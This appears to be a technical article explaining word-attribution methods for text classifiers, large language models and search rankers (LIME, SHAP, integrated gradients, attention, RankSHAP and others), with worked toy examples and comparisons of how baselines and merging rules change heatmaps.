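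Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, because the number of word sets doubles with each extra word. A sentence of 20 words has 1,048,576 sets. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, fits the same kind of linear formula as LIME but replaces the weights. A copy that keeps *s* of the *n* words has the weight

$$\pi(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

For a text of ten words, a copy with one or nine words has a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five words has a weight of about 0.0014. The full and empty texts have infinite weights, which force the formula to match the classifier exactly on both. If every possible copy is included, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. In practice, Kernel SHAP estimates these values from a sample of copies.

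### Gradients and integrated gradients

A neural network turns each token into a vector, often hundreds of numbers long, and calculates the score from these vectors. Small changes to the numbers produce small changes in the score, so developers can measure a slope, or gradient, for every number without deleting anything. A common attribution multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products for each word:

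$$\phi_i=\sum_k x_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

Here *x*ᵢₖ is the *k*th number in the vector of word *i*. The calculation takes one forward run of the network to get the score and one backward run to get all the gradients, however many words the text contains.

To apply this to "not bad", let *a* and *b* be the amounts of "not" and "bad" present, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully present. The formula *f(a, b)* = −0.2*a* − 0.8*b* + 1.4*ab* reproduces all four scores. When both words are fully present, the slope is −0.2 + 1.4 = +1.2 for "not" and −0.8 + 1.4 = +0.6 for "bad". These slopes equal the leave-one-out attributions in this example, but in a real network the gradient for a word and the effect of deleting it can differ considerably.

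Gradients fail when a score has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example *f(x)* = 1 − *e*⁻⁵ˣ. As *x* rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the slope at *x* = 1 is only 0.034. Gradient attribution would therefore treat the feature as nearly irrelevant even though it produced the entire output.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this problem by measuring the slope all along the way. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input *x′*, which represents the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*:

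$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The fraction α is how much of the line has been covered so far. In the "not bad" formula, the values for both words rise together from 0 to 1. The slope for "not" is −0.2 + 1.4α, which averages +0.5 over the line, and the slope for "bad" is −0.8 + 1.4α, which averages −0.1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the real input's score and the baseline's.

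Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because the effect of the combination is a simple product. They differ in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values credit half to each number, because the output is zero whenever either number is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

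Computers approximate the integral by adding up gradients at regular steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to get within 5% of the integral. They advised developers to check the total and add steps if it is off. In one test, they coloured the words of questions by how each word affected a model's prediction of the type of answer. "How many" pointed to a number, as expected, but the name "charles" pointed to a yes/no answer, a pattern the model had picked up by accident.

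They also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy a set of reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove that, for each of four other sets of requirements, integrated gradients is the only method in a defined class that satisfies the set. As with SHAP, the proofs don't determine the baseline, so the user must choose it.

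### What the baseline changes

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline in which every word's vector is all zeros. They acknowledged that no real text corresponds to this baseline, but found that it worked well because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. The points between the baseline and the input don't correspond to real texts either, since no word has a vector halfway between zero and the vector for "bad".

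*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) shows how the route from the baseline to the input can distort the result. Murphy and Shrestha added a small bump to a mathematical function, far from the point whose output they wanted to explain, and moved it around. The integrated gradients changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point. SHAP avoids that line but switches each feature from unknown to fully known in one jump, which causes other distortions. Murphy and Shrestha's method reveals each feature gradually, using averages over many possible inputs. They tested it on images and tables, but not on text.

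A different baseline can reverse a word's colour even when the method and the model stay the same. With neither word in the baseline, integrated gradients gives "bad" −0.1. With only "not" in the baseline, "bad" gets +0.6 and "not" gets 0. With only "bad" in the baseline, "not" gets +1.2 and "bad" gets 0. The +0.6 and +1.2 are the two leave-one-out attributions, which don't add up to the score because each is measured from a different baseline.

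The methods therefore answer different questions about the same word:

| Question about "bad" in "not bad" | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much would the score fall if the text lost this word? | +0.6 |
| How much does the word add on average, over all orders of building up the text? | −0.1 |
| What is the word's coefficient in a linear formula that imitates the classifier near this text? | −0.1 or +0.32, depending on the weights |
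| How much of the change from an empty text to this one comes from the word, if both words grow together? | −0.1 |

Someone who wants to edit the review needs the answer to the first question, because it predicts the edit's effect, while someone who wants to explain the whole score needs contributions that add up to it. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unnamed or present the result as the only correct one.

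Attribution methods also often disagree outside toy examples. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and co-workers compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order.

### Attention weights

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in many layers. In each layer, the model updates a token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, and attention weights set the proportions of the mix. The weight that a token gives to token *i* is

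$$a_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The model calculates a vector *q* from the token it is updating and a vector *k* from each token it can draw on, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The attention weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they look like importance scores. They require no extra computation because the model already calculates them to make its prediction.

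A model has many sets of attention weights, so a developer has to choose which to show. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) took the weights from the special token that BERT uses for classification, in the model's second-to-last layer. They averaged these over the layer's "heads", which are parallel sets of weights, and when BERT had split a word into pieces, they added up the weights of the pieces. A method called attention rollout instead multiplies together the weights of all layers.

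Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the score. Weights of 0.4 for "not" and 0.6 for "bad", for example, would suggest only that "bad" mattered more. The weights also cannot be worked out from the four scores in the example, because two networks can give every text the same score and have different attention weights.

Jain and colleagues point out that by the later layers, the vector at the position of "bad" may also contain information from "not", so a high attention weight shown over "bad" may reflect both words. Sundararajan and colleagues note that attention is only one of several ways a word can affect the output. Researchers still disagree about how much attention weights explain, and the section "Whether the highlighted words are the ones the model used" covers the evidence.

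### Models that select words before they classify

Select-then-predict models, like the selector and predictor that labelled the film review about Iran, avoid scoring words after the event. Researchers use the term "rationale" for the words that the selector passes on. In an early version, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained both components together to minimise

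$$\lVert \text{enc}(z,x)-y\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

Here *z*ₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word *t* and 0 otherwise. The first term is the error between enc(*z*, *x*), the prediction from the selected words, and *y*, the correct answer. The second term penalises long rationales and the third penalises breaks in them, so the selector tends to keep a few whole phrases. The training data contained no marked rationales, so the selector had to learn which words were enough for a good prediction.

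Lei and colleagues trained the model to predict beer ratings from reviews. For appearance ratings, 96.3% of the words it selected came from sentences that annotators had labelled as about appearance. An attention-based model reached 80.6% when selecting about the same number of words. This comparison measures plausibility, or how closely a model's highlights match people's.

This kind of training is difficult because each word is either kept or dropped, so the selection can't be improved through small, gradual changes. Jain and colleagues proposed a simpler procedure called FRESH. They trained an ordinary classifier and used its attention or gradients to score the words in each text. They then kept either the highest-scoring words or the continuous stretch with the highest total score, between 10% and 30% of the text depending on the dataset. Finally, they trained a new classifier on these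 extracts alone. The original word scores do not have to be faithful, because FRESH explains the new classifier, which receives only the extracts.

As the Iran example showed, this guarantee doesn't cover the choice of words. The format is also less informative than a heatmap, since it shows which words the predictor received but not how much each one affected the prediction or in which direction.

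A strict length limit can change the prediction. If the selector could keep only one word of "not bad", a classifier with the scores in the example would return −0.2 or −0.8, so it would classify praise as criticism.

### Scoring the prompt of a large language model

Large language models can classify text without being trained for the task. A user puts a review and an instruction in the prompt, and the model generates a label such as "Negative". The original attribution methods can treat the model's score for that word as the classifier's score, but the methods differ widely in what they require.

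| Method | Runs of the model for one explanation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per word, plus one for the full text | Output scores |
| LIME | One per copy (Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000) | Output scores |
| Shapley values | 2ⁿ for an exact result with *n* words, or one per sampled copy with Kernel SHAP | Output scores |
| Gradient times input | One forward and one backward | Internal calculations |
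| Integrated gradients | Typically 20 to 300 forward and backward | Internal calculations |
| Attention weights | One forward | Internal calculations |
| Select-then-predict | One of the selector and one of the classifier | Control over training |

LIME's 5,000 copies took less than three seconds on a laptop in 2016, but the model was a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees. Running a large language model 5,000 times on a long prompt takes far more computation. Sun describes recent work that adapts all the main families of methods to these models. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) notes that the newest methods tend to combine several strategies.

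That paper uses AttnLRP, a method based on layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the output score and works backwards through the network. At every layer, each unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass, but developers have to choose the rules for dividing the shares, and different rules can produce different heatmaps.

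Other current methods combine attention with gradients. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) presents one called Grad-ELLM. Attention determines how strongly the model draws on each prompt token, and gradients determine which parts of that information affected the label. The gradients thus provide a connection to the particular word the model generated, which attention weights alone lack.

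*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines three measurements: how tokens influence one another across layers, how much information the model loses when a token is masked, and how the slope itself changes (second-order effects). Second-order effects matter in the formula for "not bad" because the slope for "bad" is −0.8 when "not" is absent and +0.6 when it is fully present, and a single gradient captures only one of these values.

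Developers also have to decide which part of the output to explain. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents separate gradient methods for explaining the score of one possible next token, the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, and the model's uncertainty. In tests that removed tokens from the input, the last two methods significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

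The choice is harder when the answer is longer than a label, because a language model generates each token using the ones before it. If it writes a reason and then a label, the reason is both part of the output and part of the input for the label. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution score has no fixed meaning until someone specifies what it is supposed to explain. The reason may rightly get most of the credit if the score is meant to explain the label given everything before it. But crediting the reason doesn't show which parts of the review led to the whole answer, because the reason is part of that answer and also needs explaining.

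One solution is to treat the whole response as a single event. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(r\mid p)=\prod_t P(r_t\mid p,\,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each prompt token by how much including it raises the probability of the response *r* given the prompt *p*. This is close to what leave-one-out measures, with the response in place of the label.

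Many of the strongest models are available only through a paid online interface, which rules out methods that need gradients or attention. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes TokenSHAP, which uses only the text the model generates. The method sends the model many versions of the prompt with different tokens missing and measures how similar each response is to the original. A token's score is the average difference in similarity between versions with and without it.

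Some of the difference these scores measure may be chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. TokenSHAP also compares responses by the words they contain, giving more weight to rare words. If removing a token changed "positive" to "negative" in a long answer, the two answers would still share nearly all their words, so the token could get a low score even though removing it reversed the classification.

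*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses a separate model to estimate which prompt sentences influenced a chosen part of a language model's output. This requires no further calls to the language model when a user asks for an explanation. Each explanation is therefore a prediction of how the language model would behave, and its quality depends on how well the separate model has learned that behaviour.

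Vitale and colleagues also score units larger than tokens. Their own method, FeatureSHAP, divides a programming prompt into meaningful parts, such as the task description and each requirement, because developers don't think about prompts one token at a time. Shapley values also take much less computation with larger units, because a prompt with five parts has only 32 possible combinations of parts, however many tokens it contains.

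Grouping words can resolve the disagreement over "not bad". If the phrase counts as one unit, leave-one-out and Shapley values both give it +0.4, because there is no longer a combined effect to divide between the two words. But someone has to choose the units before the calculation, and the score for a long unit doesn't show which of its words mattered.

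## How words are scored for a ranking

Attribution methods for classifiers divide one number, the score for a label, among the words of a text. A search engine instead produces a ranking of many documents, which no single number represents. A page's rank also depends on the other pages. If the engine added eight higher-scoring pages to its collection, the first page would drop to ninth even though its own score stayed the same.

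*EXS* (Singh, 2018) describes a search system that answers three questions about a ranking: why a document is relevant to the query, why it ranks above another document, and which meaning of the query the ranker has favoured. Researchers similarly divide explanation methods into pointwise methods, which explain one document's score, pairwise methods, which explain why one document ranks above another, and listwise methods, which explain the whole order.

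These targets can require different highlights. Suppose someone searches for "are grapes toxic to dogs" and a ranker puts document A above document B. The word "grapes" adds 1.5 to each document's score. "Toxic" adds 0.4 to A's score and doesn't occur in B. No other word affects the scores, so A scores 1.9 and B scores 1.5.

A pointwise heatmap of A is brightest on "grapes", which supplies 79% of the score, but "grapes" gives A no advantage over B. Removing the word from both documents would still leave A ahead by 0.4. A ranks higher only because of "toxic"; without that word, the two would tie.

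### The score of one document

In its basic form, EXS is a pointwise method whose features are the words of the document. It applies LIME to the ranker, using 2,000 shortened copies of the document, and shows the coefficients as a bar chart. Green bars mark words that make the document relevant, and red bars mark words that make it less relevant.

LIME expects the probability of a label, whereas a ranker's score has no fixed scale. Singh offers three ways to turn a copy's score into a probability that the copy is relevant:

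- The probability is 1 if the copy outscores the document in position *k* of the results, and 0 otherwise.
- The probability is the copy's score divided by the top document's score, up to a maximum of 1.
- The probability falls with the position the copy would take in the results, and is 0 below position *k*.

This choice can change the explanation. Under the rule about position *k*, suppose the document there scores 1.0. A copy of A that keeps only "grapes" beats this score and a copy that keeps only "toxic" doesn't, so "grapes" gets all the credit. If the document in position *k* scores 0.3 instead, either word alone is enough to beat it, and with equally weighted copies the two words share the credit equally, even though neither the ranker nor document A has changed. Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) report in *RankSHAP* that different settings of EXS produce contradictory attributions.

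LIRME, a pointwise method by Verma and Ganguly, doesn't need the conversion because, according to Anand and colleagues, it fits the linear formula directly to the ranker's scores. In the example, that would give 1.5 for "grapes" and 0.4 for "toxic".

Singh demonstrated EXS on a neural ranker with the query "Rail Strikes" and a collection of news articles. For the top article, "unrest" and "walkouts" counted in favour and "jimmy" counted against. To show how the ranker had interpreted the query, EXS added up each word's coefficients over all the top documents, which brought out "transport" and "union". The words are sensible, but Singh reports no measure of fidelity, so the demonstration shows plausibility at most. Adding up pointwise scores also makes the problem with "grapes" worse, since over documents A and B "grapes" would total 3.0 and "toxic" 0.4.

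### Why one document is above another

For a pairwise explanation, EXS removes words from A as before and counts the altered copy as relevant only if it still outscores B. In the "Rail Strikes" results, this method identified "railway" and "union" as the words that put one article above another.

The procedure removes words from A but not from B, and this affects the result. A copy of A without "grapes" scores 0.4 and ranks below B, which still contains the word. A copy without "toxic" scores 1.5 and ties with B. A ranks above B only when it has both words, so each word gets half the credit. If a tie counted as a win for A, "grapes" would get all the credit.

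To find out what separates the two documents, the program has to remove each word from both at once and explain the difference between their scores. Shapley values make this easy, because the attributions for a difference equal the difference between the attributions:

$$\phi_i(s_A-s_B)=\phi_i(s_A)-\phi_i(s_B)$$

"Grapes" then gets 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, and "toxic" gets 0.4 − 0 = 0.4.

Measuring fidelity requires a way to compare orders. The usual procedure gives each document the sum of the attributions of the words it contains, sorts the documents by this sum and compares the result with the ranker's order. The comparison uses Kendall's tau:

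$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here *n* is the number of documents, *C* is the number of pairs in the same order in both lists, and *D* is the number of pairs in opposite orders. Identical lists score 1 and reversed lists score −1. Ten documents form 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.47 means that about 33 pairs are in the right order and 12 are not.

Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022) ran this test in *Rank-LIME* on the top ten documents for each of 50 queries, keeping only the eight most important words of each explanation. They built explanations of whole lists from EXS's pointwise and pairwise explanations and compared them with their own listwise method. T5 in the table is a Google language model that other researchers had trained to rank passages.

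| Source of the attributions | BM25 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| EXS, pointwise, averaged over the documents | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| EXS, pairwise, with more weight on documents far apart in the list | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Rank-LIME, listwise | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The closer the target is to the order itself, the better the explanation reproduces that order, but the gaps between methods depend partly on the limit of eight words. In the grapes example, pointwise attributions of 1.5 for "grapes" and 0.4 for "toxic" reproduce the order perfectly, because they add up to the ranker's own scores. They fail only when there is room for just one word, because the pointwise explanation keeps "grapes", which leaves the documents tied, while a good listwise explanation keeps "toxic". A heatmap has the same weakness, since readers notice the few brightest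 words.

### The whole order

A listwise method changes the texts and measures how their order changes. Chowdhury and colleagues' Rank-LIME uses the words of the query and all the listed documents as features. It alters how often the words occur, reruns the ranker and looks for one set of word weights that reproduces the resulting orders. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two orders agree, can't guide the fitting because it changes in jumps as documents swap places, so they tried four smooth substitutes. Rank-LIME also accounts for which words tend to occur together. Changing several words at a time instead of one raised fidelity for BERT from 0.43 to 0.49, but increased the time per explanation from 340 to 500 seconds.

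*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) applies Shapley values to rankers that use dozens of numerical signals about each document instead of its words. SHAP divides a single number among the features, so the ranking must first be reduced to one number. *RankingSHAP* mostly uses Kendall's tau between the original order and the order produced with some signals hidden. It hides a signal by giving every document in the list the same substitute value, taken from other data, so that the signal can no longer distinguish them.

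Applying the same calculation to words solves the grapes problem. When "toxic" is present, A ranks first and tau is 1, whether or not "grapes" is present. Without "toxic", the documents tie and tau is 0.

| Quantity explained | Texts that lose words | "grapes" | "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | A | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Whether A beats B's score | A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A's lead over B | A and B | 0 | 0.4 |
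| Agreement with the original order (tau) | A and B | 0 | 1 |

Heuss and colleagues give a similar example with an invented program that ranks job applicants. Failing to meet the minimum requirements cuts an applicant's score by 90%, so meeting them is normally the most important signal. For one vacancy, all the applicants meet the requirements. SHAP applied to the individual scores still ranks that signal as the most important, while RankingSHAP gives it a value close to zero.

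For another vacancy, the requirements also count for little, but the applicant's university counts for a lot, because the program waives the requirements for applicants from one favoured university. A developer couldn't tell this from a single attribution, but could see that something was unusual by comparing the vacancies.

To measure accuracy, Heuss and colleagues estimated the Shapley values with a much larger sample and treated the results as the true values. On a dataset with 46 signals, RankingSHAP placed the three most important signals an average of 0.1 positions from their true rank, compared with 2.7 for pointwise SHAP. On a dataset with 136 signals, the figures were 0.7 and 24.1. The comparison favours RankingSHAP because the values treated as true use the same definition of importance as the method. It shows that RankingSHAP calculates importance under that definition well and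 that pointwise attributions are a poor substitute.

RankSHAP returns to words. When it hides a word, it deletes every occurrence from the query and all the documents. Instead of tau, it uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure of the quality of search results that gives more weight to the top of the list:

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{rel_j}{\log_2(j+1)}$$

Here *rel*ⱼ is the relevance of the document in position *j*, and NDCG is the DCG divided by its highest possible value. Human ratings of relevance are often unavailable, so RankSHAP can use the ranker's own scores. In the grapes example, document A is first, so its score of 1.9 counts in full. Document B is second, so its score of 1.5 counts as 0.95, and the DCG is 2.85. Swapping the documents lowers the DCG to 2.70, which gives an NDCG of 0.95. The word "grapes" again gets a score of zero.

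Heuss and colleagues say RankingSHAP keeps the properties that make Shapley values attractive, such as contributions that add up to the total, but Chowdhury and colleagues conclude in *RankSHAP* that it has none of the four properties they require. Their analysis, however, uses a version in which tau compares the ranker's order with that of a fitted formula. In Heuss and colleagues' definition, tau first turns each order into a number, which ordinary SHAP then divides into contributions, so the properties hold. The remaining choice is whether to divide up similarity to the original order or the quality of the results.

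*RankSHAP* also includes a study with 30 people. Each saw ten sets of five short passages, with bar charts of word attributions from a randomly chosen method. They ranked the passages by importance and guessed the query. The table shows these results alongside those of the automatic fidelity test, which kept seven words per explanation. All figures are for a BERT ranker on MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing queries with matching passages.

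| Attributions | Fidelity, 10 documents | Fidelity, 100 documents | People's order (tau) | Similarity of guessed query (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| EXS | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RankingSHAP, applied to words | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

People did better than chance even with random attributions, probably because they could judge the passages for themselves. RankSHAP's lead over RankingSHAP was much smaller with people (0.04) than in the automatic test (0.14), and a gap of 0.04 is weak evidence with about 60 sets of passages per method. Participants saw bar charts, so the study doesn't show how well they would have read the same numbers as colours.

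All the methods lose fidelity as the list grows, because a single weight per word has to account for more documents. One weight can't reflect, for example, that "toxic" occurs once in one document and five times in another. This limits fidelity even for simple rankers. BM25's formula gives the exact contribution of every word to every document's score, but RankSHAP's fidelity for BM25 was only 0.63 with ten documents, which means that nearly a fifth of the document pairs were in the wrong order.

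A reader of the explanation may also not know how the change in the ranking was measured. In *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld (2026) study Shapley values for the weights that a ranker gives to columns of numbers. They distinguish effects on the whole list, on which items reach the top *k*, and on the position of one item. A column could matter greatly for one of these and not at all for another. Calculating the values exactly is feasible for some combinations of ranker and measure and intractable for others, but random sampling gives good approximations.

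Another listwise approach explains a neural ranker with words that may not occur in the query. Saha, Dutta and colleagues (2026) reason in *Towards Explaining Query Expansion Performance in Information Retrieval* that if adding "poisonous" and "raisins" to the query makes BM25 produce nearly the same order as the neural ranker, the neural ranker may already have been matching those ideas. Rank correlation again measures the fidelity. A high correlation shows that BM25 with the longer query closely matches the ranker's order on this list, but the ranker could have reached that order in another way.

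### When the score belongs to pairs of words

Dense retrievers, which turn the query and the document into separate vectors, make such matches between different words routinely. The score is the similarity of the two vectors, often their dot product. If each vector were simply the sum of its words' vectors, the score would be

$$s(q,d)=\Bigl(\sum_i q_i\Bigr)\cdot\Bigl(\sum_j d_j\Bigr)=\sum_i\sum_j q_i\cdot d_j$$

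with one term for every pair of a query word *i* and a document word *j*. A heatmap of the document adds up all the terms for each document word and discards the information about which query words were involved. Take two invented retrievers that compare the query words "grapes" and "toxic" with a document that contains "raisins" and "poisonous".

| Query word and document word | Sensible retriever | Confused retriever |
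|---|---|---|
| "grapes" and "raisins" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "grapes" and "poisonous" | 0 | 0.4 |
| "toxic" and "raisins" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "toxic" and "poisonous" | 0.4 | 0 |

Both retrievers produce the same heatmap of the document, with 0.6 on "raisins" and 0.4 on "poisonous". Colouring the query as well doesn't distinguish them, since "grapes" and "toxic" get 0.5 each in both cases. Only the scores for pairs of query and document words show which retriever matched the words correctly.

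Real encoders mix information between words, so developers have to estimate how much each pair of a query word and a document word contributes to the score. The simplest way is to take the full score, subtract the score without the query word and the score without the document word, and add the score without either. Moeller and co-workers instead extended integrated gradients to two inputs for Siamese encoders, which process both texts with the same network. BiLRP similarly extends layer-wise relevance propagation to two inputs. It traces each entry of the two vectors back to the words of its own text. Then, for every pair of words, it multiplies the results entry by entry and adds up the products.

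The result is a grid of scores, one for each pair of query word and document word, which is too much to show by colouring the text once. A six-word query and a 200-word document have 1,200 pairs. An interface could draw lines between the words in the strongest pairs, or colour the document for one query word at a time.

*Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (Yüksel, 2025) applies integrated gradients to the query with the document fixed, then to the document with the query fixed, using padding tokens (meaningless fillers) as the baseline input. It compares retrievers before and after they are adapted to a new field by training on artificial queries written for documents in that field. Adaptation improved retrieval, raising NDCG for the top ten documents from 0.65 to 0.72 on COVID-19 research and from 0.27 to 0.37 on financial questions.

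For a query about complications of COVID-19, the word "corona" raised the score although the query didn't contain it. After adaptation, the financial retriever gave more weight to "hedge" and "gold" and less to "is" and "french". The clearest result was that title words in the COVID-19 collection lowered a document's score before adaptation and raised it afterwards. The documents used for the adaptation training began with their titles, so the model may have learned to rely on that position.

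Most of these findings come from a close reading of a few queries. To summarise a ranking, Yüksel adds up each word's attributions over the top 25 documents. This sum again favours words that all the documents share, like "grapes". When each text has separate attributions, readers also cannot tell which query word "corona" matched.

The choice of baseline also affects the scores. In 2019, Fernando and co-workers applied DeepSHAP to neural rankers. DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values by comparing the signals inside a network with those produced by a reference input, which is a document when the network is a ranker. Chowdhury and colleagues report in *RankSHAP* that different reference documents gave attributions with little correlation for the same query, and in *Rank-LIME* that the attributions differed considerably from those of LIME.

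The grapes example suggests why the choice of reference can matter so much in a ranking. Measured against an empty document, A's attributions are 1.5 for "grapes" and 0.4 for "toxic". Measured against document B, they are 0 and 0.4. Both sets of attributions are correct, but the first explains A's score and the second explains its lead over B.

### Learned features instead of words

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xetrieval* that single tokens are too small a unit to show which ideas connect a query with a document. Their method explains a match by learned features with short descriptions, such as "Surplus value and capitalist profit". The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few features in a large dictionary. A language model writes each feature's description after reading texts that strongly activate it. The explanation consists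 of the features active in both the query and the document.

Some meanings are hard to find in a document's vector because the text never states them. Cai and colleagues therefore had a language model write a summary, a statement of purpose and a set of questions and answers for each training document. They then trained small networks to predict the vectors of these texts from the document's original vector. A feature counts as shared if it is active in the query and in either the document's original vector or any of the three predicted ones.

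One example pairs a question about Marx's account of profit with a passage on surplus value. An ordinary sparse autoencoder found shared features with descriptions like "Detailed explanations of concepts", which would fit almost any textbook. Xetrieval found three specific features, but two of them were active only in the predicted vectors, which the retriever had not used to calculate the score.

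To check whether the features mattered anyway, Cai and colleagues removed the corresponding directions from the original document vector and recalculated the score. Similarity to the query fell on all seven datasets, and by more on average than with the same number of features from the ordinary autoencoder. Similarity rose when they kept only the selected directions and, overall, when they removed features that the query didn't share. This is good evidence that the selected features affect the score as a group, but it doesn't show that each one does or that its description is right.

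Xetrieval also requires access to the retriever's vectors, which many commercial services don't provide. A feature like "Surplus value and capitalist profit" applies to the whole document, so the explanation doesn't show a searcher which words to look at.

### Rankers that select sentences first

Another way to connect a score to the text is to restrict the ranker's input. *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking* (Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand, 2021) applies the select-then-predict design to search. A selector scores every sentence of a document against the query, and a BERT ranker then receives only the query and the *k* highest-scoring sentences, usually 20, which serve as the explanation.

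The selector either keeps a sentence or drops it, which makes it hard to train. Leonhardt and colleagues add random noise to its scores so that it picks different sentences during training, and they replace the hard choice with gradual weights when calculating how to improve it. The ranker still receives the selected sentences unchanged. The selector and ranker can then learn together from examples of relevant and irrelevant documents, without anyone marking the important sentences.

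The restriction did not reduce accuracy much. On one standard test, the system reached an NDCG of 0.597 for the top 20 results, compared with 0.581 for a BERT ranker that read the beginning of each document and 0.492 for a system that used randomly chosen sentences. On two other collections, it scored slightly below the BERT ranker.

The selected sentences can expose mistakes. For a query about how long to hold the bow pose in yoga, one version of the system ranked a page about hunting bows fifth, and the page's highest-scoring sentence described drawing a bow to release an arrow. In another test, Leonhardt and colleagues added the sentence "THIS IS A BUG." to every relevant document in both the training and the test data. The ranker learned to rely on it, and the selector gave it the highest score in nearly all cases, so a developer who read the explanations would have found the fault immediately.

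However, twenty sentences make a long explanation, and the ranker may have relied on just one of them. The selector's errors also need a separate explanation. For a claim about naval ranks, the selector left out the only sentence in the article on rear admirals that settled the question, and the article ranked 23rd. The sentences that the ranker received don't show this omission. They also explain each document separately, so the sentence about grapes could appear in the explanations of both A and B.

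Leonhardt and colleagues tested the selections on 80 people, who made 960 judgments about whether a document was relevant to a query. Each of the 30 queries had one relevant and one irrelevant document. Participants saw either the full text or the 5, 10 or 15 sentences that the selector had scored highest. They took longer with longer texts, even though they also used their browser's search function more often. Their accuracy stayed roughly the same and was highest with 15 sentences.

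The study shows that people can judge relevance from a few selected sentences, and that this saves them time. The researchers take this as evidence that the explanations are faithful, but the study doesn't measure faithfulness. The ranker normally reads 20 sentences, so participants who saw five had only part of its input. Participants also didn't have to predict a document's position or say why it ranked above another.

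## How scores become colours and how readers see them

To draw a heatmap, a program turns attribution numbers into colours, and readers turn the colours back into a judgement about which words mattered. Either step can go wrong even when every number is correct. (The next section, "Whether the highlighted words are the ones the model used", deals with numbers that aren't.)

### From tokens to words

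A word may consist of several tokens, so a program that colours whole words has to merge the tokens' scores. *DePass* (2025), which presents an attribution method for language models, gives the example of "Catalonia", which the tokenizer splits into "Catal" and "onia". The word's importance may be spread over both tokens, or one token may get most of it because it triggers recall of the full word in the model.

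Researchers merge the scores of word pieces in different ways. Jain and colleagues added up the pieces' attention weights, while *Learning to Explain* (2026) gives each word the highest score among its pieces. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages scores when merging tokens into sentences.

The rule for combining token scores into word scores can determine which word is brightest. Suppose a classifier labels a review as negative. It splits "disappointing" into "disappoint", which contributes +0.6 to that label, and "ing", which contributes −0.2. The word "plot" is a single token that contributes +0.5.

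| Merging rule | "disappointing" | "plot" | Brighter word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.4 | 0.5 | "plot" |
| Highest score | 0.6 | 0.5 | "disappointing" |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.5 | "plot" |

Methods such as SHAP produce contributions that add up to the model's score, and only summing them keeps that total. Averaging dilutes high scores in long units. If one token in a 30-token sentence scores 0.9 and the rest score zero, the sentence averages 0.03. A three-token sentence with 0.1 on each token would look more than three times as important, although its total is a third as large.

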